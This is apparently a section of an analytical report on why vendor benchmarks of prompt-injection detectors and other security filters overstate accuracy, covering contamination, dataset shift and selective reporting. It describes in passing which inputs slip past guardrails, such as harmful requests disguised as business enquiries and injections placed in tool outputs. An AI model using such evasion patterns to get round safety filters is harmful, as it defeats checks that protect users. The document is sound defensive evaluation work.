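Four detectors appear in both PINT and the Edinburgh test. One appears under different names because the injection scanner in LLM Guard can run version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, and did so in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. The table converts the Edinburgh results to balanced accuracy, the most natural counterpart to the PINT score.

| Detector | PINT score | Edinburgh, prompt alone | Edinburgh, with system prompt | Deepset |
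|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 98% | 72% | 78% | 85% |
| ProtectAI version 2 / LLM Guard | 92% | 74% | 60% | 70% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 84% | 65% | 70% | 69% |
| LangKit | 80% | 56% | 65% | 67% |

All four products scored 13 to 32 points lower in the outside test, but Lakera Guard still came first in two of the three outside columns and a close second in the other. PINT may therefore be a fair guide to which of these products was better in 2024, even though its percentages were far too high for the prompts that Palit and Woods used.

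The differences between the columns are only a rough measure of the gap. If the PINT score is not balanced accuracy, the columns use different metrics. The products may also have changed between the tests, since Lakera measured Azure's in April 2024, at least four months before the Edinburgh researchers ran their tests. LLM Guard applies its own threshold to ProtectAI's model, and the LangKit figures are for only one of its two scanners. The Edinburgh prompts are also not necessarily more typical of real traffic than Lakera's.

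Lakera's later claims about false alarms are harder to reconcile with outside results. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation by a competing vendor, cites a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2% from Lakera's product literature, measured on an internal Lakera benchmark with a feature that adapts the detector's calibration. At a true rate of 0.2%, seven false alarms in 121 prompts would almost never happen. But the claim is for a product released about a year after the Edinburgh test, and it probably concerns easier benign prompts. The choice of prompts matters a lot, since the rate on the Deepset prompts was only 0.75% (three false alarms in 399). *Gate AI* reasonably treats vendors' self-evaluations as upper bounds on performance, and its own results call for the same caution.

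### Later academic and vendor tests

Rebuff fared much better in another comparison of open-source tools. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff on prompts designed to make a model reveal its system prompt. They built a working application, kept only attacks that reliably succeeded against it, and collected 1,000 examples of each of 11 kinds of attack, along with 1,000 legitimate prompts. They recommend Vigil where false alarms must be as rare as possible and Rebuff for average needs.

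Palit and Woods had found Rebuff unusable. Both findings can be right, because Gakh and Bahsi compared the tools at their best performance, on a single type of attack, and against ordinary requests to one application. Checking that the attacks work is an improvement, but the 11,000 attacks are variations on only 11 kinds.

By October 2026, researchers were testing detectors on the material that AI agents read. Liu reports false positive rates from 0% to over 90% for 15 detectors on harmless outputs from agents' tools. Results on ordinary text did not predict these rates. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, another agent benchmark.

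The detectors ranked in a fairly similar order on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. This suggests that a buyer can learn something about a detector's false alarms in one agent from a test on another.

Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails built into AI platforms. It found that they varied widely in how many harmful prompts they blocked, and that the most sensitive ones often flagged harmless queries, especially requests to review code. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that built-in protection falls short. Still, the finding on code fits Liu's results, since programs and tool outputs both look unlike ordinary prose.

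### SecureIQLab's 2026 test of AI security products

SecureIQLab, the Texas laboratory that tests web application firewalls, planned the first large comparison of commercial products for 2026. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a non-commissioned test with 32 scenarios. Eight scenarios cover what users send to the model, 13 cover what the model sends back, and three cover the documents it retrieves. The other eight test for false alarms.

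The false-alarm scenarios use the kinds of benign input most likely to confuse a detector, including training material that discusses prompt injection, malicious text quoted for analysis, order numbers that resemble passwords, and long contracts. The results should therefore be more informative than those of SecureIQLab's firewall tests, in which almost no product blocked a legitimate shopper. A high false positive rate on these scenarios would still overstate how often a detector raises false alarms in everyday use.

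Each product runs on the vendor's recommended default settings, without custom rules. The laboratory combines automated and manual attacks, repeats every test case, and lets vendors dispute the preliminary results. It gives full credit if a product blocks an attack and logs it, 75% if it blocks without logging, 25% if it only logs, and nothing otherwise. A product that blocks every attack but logs none therefore scores 75%, the same as one that blocks and logs two-thirds of attacks and only logs the rest, even though the first is much better for a buyer who wants to stop attacks.

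The overall score will also not be a detection rate for prompt injection. Only five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their titles. Others test for leaked card numbers, floods of requests and invented academic citations. SecureIQLab weights the results by risk but doesn't give the weights in its plan. Buyers would need the scores for individual scenarios to judge how well a product detects prompt injection.

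SecureIQLab considered 18 vendors, including Akamai, Cloudflare, F5, Google, Imperva and Palo Alto Networks. The list includes Lakera as a Check Point product. It omits Microsoft and Amazon, so the test would not update the older results for Azure Prompt Shield or AWS Bedrock Guardrails. The test also excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date, which matches the laboratory's schedule, but no comparative results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

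Some results from the same laboratory are public because a vendor commissioned them. F5 commissioned a test of its AI Guardrails with 19,679 attacks in ten categories, and advertises that the product stopped 99.3% of direct prompt injections. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. On another page, it reports that AI Guardrails and its web application firewall together blocked 95% of prompt injections in a SecureIQLab evaluation. That implies a miss rate of 5%, about seven times the 0.7% in the first test.

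In the second evaluation, F5's web products stopped 19% of attacks on language models on their own and 97% with the AI Guardrails detector added. This is good evidence that a conventional web firewall cannot replace a dedicated detector, at least for the attacks SecureIQLab chose.

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a product directory, lists F5's AI Guardrails as the former CalypsoAI, whose detector caught 30% of attacks in the earlier Edinburgh test. The product may have improved greatly in two years, SecureIQLab's attacks may be easier, or F5 may now run it at a stricter threshold. A false positive rate would help distinguish these explanations, since a stricter threshold would normally raise it. F5 advertises one for its web firewall, which wrongly blocked 6.6% of legitimate test traffic, but gives none for AI Guardrails on either page.

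## Who wrote the test data

For all four kinds of filter, the measured detection rate depended heavily on the attacks in the test. Whoever assembles the test set decides what counts as an attack, which attacks are common and what normal traffic looks like. A vendor that tests its own product tends to make these decisions much as it did when it built the product, which can raise the score even if nobody intends to mislead.

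### What counts as an attack

Experts disagree about which prompts belong in a test of prompt-injection detectors. HiddenLayer, which sells such a detector, sorted public datasets into those it recommends, those to use with caution and those to avoid. It advises caution with the deepset collection, which Palit and Woods used, because most of its attacks try to provoke politically biased statements. It advises against Mosscap, a large dataset of password-stealing attempts published by its competitor Lakera, partly because Mosscap mixes malicious and benign text without labels. Fomin (2026) used 10,000 Mosscap entries in *When Benchmarks Lie* and counted them all as malicious. If HiddenLayer is right, Fomin's test would penalize a detector for correctly letting the benign entries through.

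HiddenLayer's reasons are sensible, but a vendor that rejects a dataset may also be rejecting attacks that its product misses. To check its judgments, HiddenLayer sent samples from four datasets to three chat models and counted how often the models refused to answer. The models refused prompts from a dataset HiddenLayer had rejected far less often than malicious prompts from two it had recommended. HiddenLayer admits that this check is rough, because the most dangerous attacks are those that a model obeys.

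The mix of test items matters as much as the definition, as the Edinburgh test showed for attacks and open-appsec's firewall comparison showed for benign requests. Developers can unknowingly make both choices in their own product's favour. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes how this happens with new statistical methods, whose developers may try early versions on certain datasets, improve the method in response, and then evaluate the finished version on those same datasets. The paper concludes that readers should treat an evaluation as provisional if it comes from the article that introduced the method, and the same caution applies to a vendor's launch figures for a security filter.

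### Cylance's malware samples

In April 2017, the technology site Ars Technica reported that Cylance, a maker of antivirus software based on machine learning, had given a prospective customer 48 malware samples for a test. According to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, Cylance's product detected all 48, and competing products detected fewer. An engineer who ran the test became suspicious of nine files. The customer, Ars Technica and other independent researchers checked them and found malware in only two. The engineer came to believe that, to win the sale, Cylance was supplying harmless files that only its own product would flag.

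Seven harmless files among 48 samples are enough to distort a comparison. A rival that caught all 41 real samples and ignored the other seven would score 85%, while a product that flagged everything would score 100%. About 14.5% of Cylance's alarms, seven out of 48, were wrong. SecurityWeek calls this figure a false positive rate, but that rate is the share of harmless files flagged, which was 100% here because Cylance's product flagged all seven. Seven such unusual files are weak evidence of how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use. The test was also too small to support a claim of near-perfect detection. By the rule of three, a product that catches 41 out of 41 samples could still miss about 7% of similar malware.

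Cylance denied cheating. In *the truth on broken samples* (2017), it admitted that it had distributed broken samples, "but only by accident". It said an automated process downloaded known malware and altered each file so that antivirus products would not recognise it as a known file. The alteration sometimes stopped a file from running. Cylance said it had fixed the process months earlier and now checked that every sample worked before sharing it. It also urged customers to collect samples from many sources and run their own tests.

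This explanation is plausible, and the checks of the nine files cannot show what Cylance intended. But the samples would probably have favoured Cylance even if every one had worked. The company made them to test its own product as well as others, so its developers had a chance to fix any weaknesses before customers saw the files. It also altered them in a way that mainly hurts products that look for known files, whereas its own product uses a file's characteristics to estimate how likely it is to be malicious.

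Cylance also made the fair criticism that antivirus products will do well in a test if the testers collect only files those products already flag. An independent tester told SecurityWeek that most laboratories avoid this problem by finding threats themselves. Cylance's harshest critics in the article, including Carbon Black and Panda, were competitors. The head of the testing company NSS Labs defended Cylance's approach but called the execution "problematic".

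In an earlier dispute with its rival Sophos, Cylance had announced that its product stopped 99.7% of 3,700 malware samples, missing 12. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* notes that Cylance had not published the full test criteria. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether those samples had problems too.

An outside laboratory also has to deal with doubtful samples, but it has less reason to keep the ones that favour a particular product. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a test in which the laboratory removed some samples before any vendor complained. Nine of the 21 vendors then gave feedback, disputing 38 samples, and the laboratory accepted 25 of the complaints. None of the disputed files was corrupted or clearly benign, and the disputes did not change any product's ranking or award.

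### Imperva's study of antivirus products

Cylance gained if its rivals scored badly. Imperva, the firewall vendor, had a reason to want low scores for antivirus products in general. In 2012 it sold protection for companies' applications and data, which competed with antivirus software for the same security budgets.

Imperva's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012) tested 82 malware samples that the company and students from the Technion in Israel had collected from decoy servers, web searches and hacker forums. Every week for six weeks, they submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a website that scanned each file with about 40 antivirus products. They concluded that the initial detection rate for a newly created virus is below 5%.

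The study's own details make this figure hard to believe. Imperva writes that 12 files had a detection rate below 25% at the first scan. If at least 25% of products detected each of the other 70, the average initial rate was at least 21%. One Trojan that the researchers followed separately started at about 30% and rose to almost 80%. The samples were also not entirely new, since all were fresh versions of known malware families, and VirusTotal had first received one, a fake installer for the Chrome browser, in February 2012.

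The headline claim also differed between documents. Imperva's *Antivirus solutions in study unable to detect newly created viruses* (2012) gives a share of products rather than of viruses, stating that fewer than 5% of the products could initially detect the viruses. Infosecurity Magazine's *AV ‘provides insufficient protection’ claims new report* quotes a third version, in which the average detection rate for a new virus is 0%.

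Antivirus companies objected to the use of VirusTotal. David Emm of Kaspersky told Infosecurity Magazine that its scanners were not necessarily the latest versions and did not include detection of malicious behaviour. A product could therefore miss a file on VirusTotal and still stop it on a customer's computer. David Harley of ESET detected "more than a whiff of marketing". Both men worked for companies with an interest in high scores, but VirusTotal also warned against using its service to compare products. Imperva printed that warning and replied that it was measuring antivirus protection in general, not comparing products. This does not answer Emm's objection, because missing features would lower the measured protection of antivirus software as a whole.

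Some of Imperva's choices worked in the products' favour. When it compared popular products, it used only samples that at least half of all products had detected by the end of the test. VirusTotal also sends new samples to antivirus companies, which probably shortened the measured delay before detection. But Imperva's advice matched its commercial interest. It argued that businesses spent too much on antivirus and should invest more in spotting abnormal access to servers, databases and files, though it did not recommend giving up antivirus.

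AV-Comparatives, an outside laboratory, took a different approach the same year. Its *retrospective proactive test 2012* (2012) tested products with updates from 1 March against 4,138 malware variants that appeared around 2 March, about 50 times as many samples as Imperva had. The dates show that the variants were new in the sense that they appeared after the updates. The test also let products react to malicious behaviour.

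### Leaving out a whole dataset

Neither dispute shows how much a filter's test results typically depend on familiar data. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured this for a prompt-injection detector. The study combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included attempts to steal passwords, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary business emails. The detector is a simple classifier that scores each prompt using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

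In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five parts, then trains the detector on four parts and tests it on the fifth, until each part has served as the test once. The detector never sees the exact test prompts in training, but it sees many others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes this advantage. The researcher sets aside one complete dataset, trains the detector on all the others, tests it on the missing one, and repeats the process for every dataset. In symbols, the result for dataset i is

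LODO_i = Metric(f_(D∖D_i), D_i)

where D is the full collection, D_i is the dataset left out, f_(D∖D_i) is the detector trained on everything else, and Metric is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin merged two datasets built on the same password task, which left 17 rounds.

With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. A random malicious prompt therefore scored below a random benign one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because Fomin calculated the second AUC from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained detectors, whose scales may differ. Across the four language models in the main comparison, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

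Six datasets have an official test portion, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test portion | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

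The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could be chance. The four large gaps are far too big to be chance. Enron contains only harmless business emails, so its results can be read as false positive rates. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none.

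A detector can do well in cross-validation by learning to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so knowing that a prompt came from one of them is enough to classify it correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89% of the time. However, the average accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Removing the features that depended most clearly on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that those features cause the gap.

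Unfamiliar attack types explain only part of the loss. When Fomin left out whole categories, such as all the datasets devoted to jailbreaks, the AUC fell by a further 2.8 points. Results also varied widely within a category. The detector correctly classified 98.9% of prompts in InjecAgent but only 63.1% in BIPIA, although both hide instructions in material that a model reads.

Zenity's commercial interest is unlikely to explain the main result, since that result lowers the score of Fomin's own detector. The paper also reports that this detector catches more hidden injections than Meta's Prompt Guard 2. That comparison deserves more caution, because Fomin chose the datasets for it.

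### Benign prompts from outside

Shire and Kim found a similar problem with benign prompts in PIDS-Bench, their September 2026 benchmark. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts there, but it blocked 31.4% of 872 benign prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions.

For this stress set, the researchers selected prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, which are more likely than most to resemble attacks. The result therefore does not estimate how many legitimate prompts a deployed detector would block. Labelling errors do not explain the result, since a second person who did not know the original labels checked 200 prompts from the wider stress set and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. The difficulty of the outside prompts also varies by detector, as ProtectAI's blocked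 only 8.3% of them at its default threshold.

Shire and Kim also wrote 600 benign prompts designed to resemble attacks, and their detector initially blocked 48.1% of them. After they added 419 similar benign examples to its training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.1% on the 600 prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the outside prompts. The F1 on held-out data barely changed. A developer who tested only on prompts like the 600 would have concluded that the problem was solved.

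The number of added examples did not seem to matter. The researchers tried pools of 100 to 419 and found no consistent improvement on the outside prompts. They did not try adding examples from public collections, which might work better. A second detector improved from 46.1% to 39.0% on the outside prompts, but the difference could be random variation between training runs.

False alarms remain a problem for much stronger models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 but flagged about 14% to 15% of benign pages.

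### Is the author or the unfamiliar data responsible?

Fomin's results are evidence about distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a filter was built on and the kind it is later used on. They do not isolate the effect of authorship, because the datasets differ in format, language and the goals of the attacks as well as in who wrote them. Fomin used the same type of detector and the same rules throughout, and the gap still reached 25 points. So if a vendor reports 95% and an outside tester measures 70%, the difference alone is not evidence that the vendor chose its data unfairly.

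The experiment with added training examples comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship, because it shows how developers can improve their results on prompts like their own without improving them on other people's. But the two sets of prompts also differ in style and subject. Shire and Kim found that the detector flagged 59.1% of outside prompts containing phrases that give the model a role or a command, such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the rest. The collection a prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect.

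Liu found that the form of the training data can matter more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the items with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Only nine attacks were new to it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from having seen an attack in training. The Horizon-Labs detector, trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, caught the most injections on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five relevant sources of its training data and found none of the benchmarks' attack texts.

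An outsider's test can therefore overstate a detector's accuracy if it happens to use the same format as the training data. A vendor can also write a hard test for its own product by choosing a format that was not in the product's training data.

Researchers have measured the effect of authorship more directly with test questions written by language models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that models tend to have an advantage on test sets they generated, which can be enough to change their ranking. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of the rules for software version numbers, found no significant advantage. Google's Gemini did worse on questions from its own family of models (70.0%) than on questions from other families (83.9%). But the test had 60 questions from a model's own family and 120 from others, so it would miss an advantage of less than about 11 percentage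 points more often than it would detect one. Neither study involved security filters, so they show only that an author's advantage is possible and does not always appear.

A method from statistics could measure the advantage for security filters. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) takes two methods for the same task, repeats each one's original evaluation, and then tests each on the datasets and criteria that the other's developers chose. Two vendors could do the same by exchanging corpora, for example Lakera and one of the competitors it tested on PINT. If A and B are the two products, their average home advantage is

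[(A's score − B's score on A's corpus) + (B's score − A's score on B's corpus)] / 2

Suppose A scores 98% and B 84% on A's corpus, while B scores 90% and A 80% on B's. The home advantage is (14 + 10) / 2, or 12 points. This average doesn't change if one corpus is harder by the same amount for both products, or if one product is better by the same amount on both corpora. It would still combine the effects of authorship and format. To separate them, both vendors would have to write new corpora in a shared format that neither had used in training.

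## Test sets that are used again

Even a fair corpus becomes less useful as developers reuse it. They may train a filter on the test items, adjust it repeatedly until it scores well on them, or test many versions and publish only the best result. Developers often do this without intending to deceive anyone. Each practice can raise a score without improving the filter, and each needs a different remedy.

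### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a maker has 20 versions of a filter, each of which truly catches 90% of attacks, and tests them all on the same 500 attacks. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 rates will average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, above the true rate. If the maker published that highest rate, it would claim about 92.5%, and a buyer would see a third more misses than that figure implies.

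Versions of one product tend to miss the same attacks, which reduces the effect. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related language models. It was 0.90 across all test questions pooled, but 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would rank, because most of the variation in that average came from a small benchmark on which the models agreed less. In the example above, the excess would be 0.8 points with a correlation of 0.90 and 1.8 points with a correlation of 0.46.

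Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard of language models. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even if its developer had tested only one version. For close rankings, ordinary sampling error is usually a bigger problem than developers testing several versions.

The best-documented case of unreported attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site let developers withhold the scores of variants they chose not to release. To measure the benefit of repeated submissions, the researchers submitted one model twice under different names. The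 two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulated spread was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

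The gain depends on how many votes each variant has when the developer chooses. The copies' intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would be expected to score about 21 points too high. New votes after the choice would gradually reduce this excess. A fixed set of 500 attacks provides no new data to correct the score, so it stays inflated.

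### Tuning against one test

If a developer fixes k versions before seeing any results, the probability that at least one measured rate is wrong by more than ε on n test items is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain. Setting this to 5% gives a margin of ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), which grows only as the square root of log k over n.

This guarantee no longer holds when the developer looks at each score before building the next version, because later versions then depend on the test items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a way to count the sequences of results the developer could see. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, k results can form up to 2^k sequences. Each sequence could have led to a different filter, so the guarantee must cover them all. Replacing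 k with 2^k in the formula makes the margin grow roughly as √(k/n). The table shows the guaranteed margins on 500 items.

| Versions tested | All fixed in advance | Each chosen after seeing earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 27 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 83 points |

These are worst-case guarantees, so typical errors are much smaller. But a determined participant can raise their score a lot without getting any better at the task. In Blum and Hardt's example, someone submits random answers to a competition and then takes a majority vote among the submissions that scored above 50%. With 4,000 test items and 400 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52% and the majority vote about 57%, although both would be right half the time on new items.

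Ordinary developers seem to do far less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and found that scores on the public leaderboard differed from those on reserved items by no more than chance would explain. Their explanation is that a developer who keeps a new version only when it is clearly better learns little about the individual test items. Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, enforces this practice by publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin.

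Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, provide stronger evidence that heavy reuse can be harmless. They built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

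Here L_S is the error on the old test set, L_D is the error on unlimited data of the same kind, and the primes mark the same errors for the new test. The first bracket is the effect of tuning, the second is the effect of any difference between the two kinds of data, and the third is sampling error.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one benchmark and by 11 to 14 on the other. The more accurate models tended to lose less. On the first benchmark, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning to the old tests had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most past results to learn from. The order of the models also barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could nearly restore the old accuracies by using only the easiest new images.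 A lower score on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, even when the testers have tried hard to copy the old test.

Those image benchmarks have at least 10,000 test items each, which makes them hard to overfit. Tests of security filters can be far smaller. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-injection detector developed with the help of a 50-prompt test written by a language model. The paper reports results for eight versions, each at its best threshold. The final version has an F1 of 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65. The runner-up scored 0.87, a difference of about two prompts from the final version's 0.92. If eight independent versions were all 87% accurate, the best would be expected to score about 7 points above its true accuracy on 50 items, before any tuning of thresholds.

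The final version's F1 was 0.71 on a separate set of 200 prompts, which Neves and colleagues call blind. Even this score uses the threshold that worked best on the same prompts. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.67, because half the prompts are harmful. Neves and colleagues do warn against tuning a threshold on test data, and describe the 50-prompt test as a feasibility check.

### Test items in the training data

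The most direct form of reuse is training on the test itself, which researchers call contamination. The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The 95.1% figure covers only attacks from BIPIA's official test half, but PIGuard had already trained on many inputs of the same form.

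When the amount of overlap is known, it limits how much a detection rate can owe to copied items. If a share c of the test attacks also appears in the training data and the measured detection rate is S, the rate on the remaining attacks is at least

(S − c) / (1 − c)

with equality if the filter caught every copied attack.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report an unusually thorough audit of their own detector. They searched its training data for passages from nearly every test they used, then removed the overlapping items and scored the detector again.

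| Test set | Overlap with training data | Score on all items | Effect of removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | detection rate 99.9% | less than 0.1 points |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | at least 21.3% | F1 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies, 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | at least 10.0% | detection rate 80.6% | 78.4% |
| ToxicChat | at least 3.2% | F1 0.51 | a change of up to 0.017 |

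For S-Eval, the formula gives 78.4%, the same as the measured result, because the detector caught nearly every attack in the category that contained all the copies. So the overlaps explain little of these scores. But Oblakov and colleagues don't treat the 99.9% as an independent estimate, because they had trained on the source of the Russian test, and removing the copies they found does not remove that source's influence.

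Their search also could not detect translations. The English prompt-injection test contains the same 4,417 attacks as the Russian one, yet the search found an overlap of only 0.07%. The detector caught 88% of the attacks in English, 12 points fewer than in Russian. Training on the Russian source could explain the gap, but another small detector in their comparison also did better in Russian, by 16 points, so the language itself may also matter.

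Duplicate files affect results more in some tests. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studies classifiers that sort malware by converting each file to a picture. Accuracy fell after the researchers removed near-duplicates. To check whether the smaller training set was responsible, they kept the test fixed and varied how many distinct and duplicate images the classifier trained on. They attribute the drop to test images that had a copy in the training data.

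Overlap can also arise before a maker does any training of its own. *Gate AI* argues that popular collections such as deepset's and BIPIA are almost certainly in the training data of the language models on which most detectors are built. That is plausible, but a detector is less prepared for an attack if its underlying model only saw it on a web page than if the detector was trained on it with the label "malicious".

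### Two dramatic drops

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten models that screen prompts for harmful requests, a broader task than detecting prompt injection. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the model may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

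The different mix of prompts does not explain the drop. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, but the drop remains when only attacks are counted. Based on Young's totals, Qwen3Guard detected about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. These figures are approximate because the listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. Sampling error is also far too small to explain the drop.

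A better explanation is that the new prompts are of a different kind. Most of the public attacks are well-known jailbreaks or openly harmful requests. Young wrote more than half of the new ones as business or research enquiries that hide their purpose. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. The message alone contains little that would justify blocking it. No model in Young's comparison classified more than 51% of the new prompts correctly, so they were hard for all the models, whatever their training data.

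If Qwen3Guard would have caught unfamiliar public attacks at the same rate as Young's new ones, the overlap formula implies that about 85% of the public attacks were in its training data. That is possible, since anyone can download them, but it is more than three times the largest overlap in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit. Contamination may well have contributed to the 57-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

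The models' ranking also changed, unlike in the image benchmarks. Across the nine models with both scores in Young's table, the rank correlation between public and new prompts is only 0.1. Contamination could cause this, but so could the mix of new prompts. Because 93% of them are attacks, a model can score well by flagging most prompts. The two best models on the new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, correctly passed only about 65% of harmless prompts overall. Young suggests that they may be better choices where new attacks are likely, but a buyer would have to weigh that against their false alarms.

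Neves and colleagues report an even larger drop for a competitor, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on their 50 prompts and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of the blind set, JBB-Behaviors. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation. They say the language model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced well-known attacks, but they don't report finding any of those prompts in ProtectAI's training data.

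The blind set also tests a different task. Its harmful items are direct requests for harmful material, with no attempt to override a model's instructions. They are not prompt injections by the usual definition, so a detector built to find injections could let them all through and still work as designed. ProtectAI's detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones.

The F1 of 0.000 for ProtectAI's detector is also not comparable with GuardNet's 0.71. Neves and colleagues say they tried many thresholds for each classifier and kept the best F1. But any detector flags everything if its threshold is low enough, and flagging everything scores 0.67 on this set, so they cannot have tried the full range of thresholds on ProtectAI's detector. The AUCs, 0.600 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.747 for GuardNet, are a fairer comparison. They suggest that ProtectAI's detector is poor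 at recognising harmful requests, but they provide little evidence about memorisation.

### Keeping a test useful

Keeping test items private, as Lakera does with its PINT benchmark, stops other developers from training on them, but the owner can still tune its own product to them. A maker can avoid this by reserving a test set and using it only once. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and scored them after the model was final. The model missed 9% of the attacks, slightly fewer than on the sets used during development. But it also flagged 56% of the safe replies, compared with 4% and 19% on two development sets, so a buyer who saw only the development results would have expected far fewer false alarms. The safe replies in the reserved set came from role-play conversations, so unfamiliar material may be the main cause of the false alarms.

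New test items solve the problem more thoroughly, since nobody can have trained on an attack that did not exist yet. The antivirus laboratories and SecureIQLab already use new items, so their scores cannot be compared across years. As a compromise, LMArena plans to mark a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in if its developer tested more than ten variants at once.

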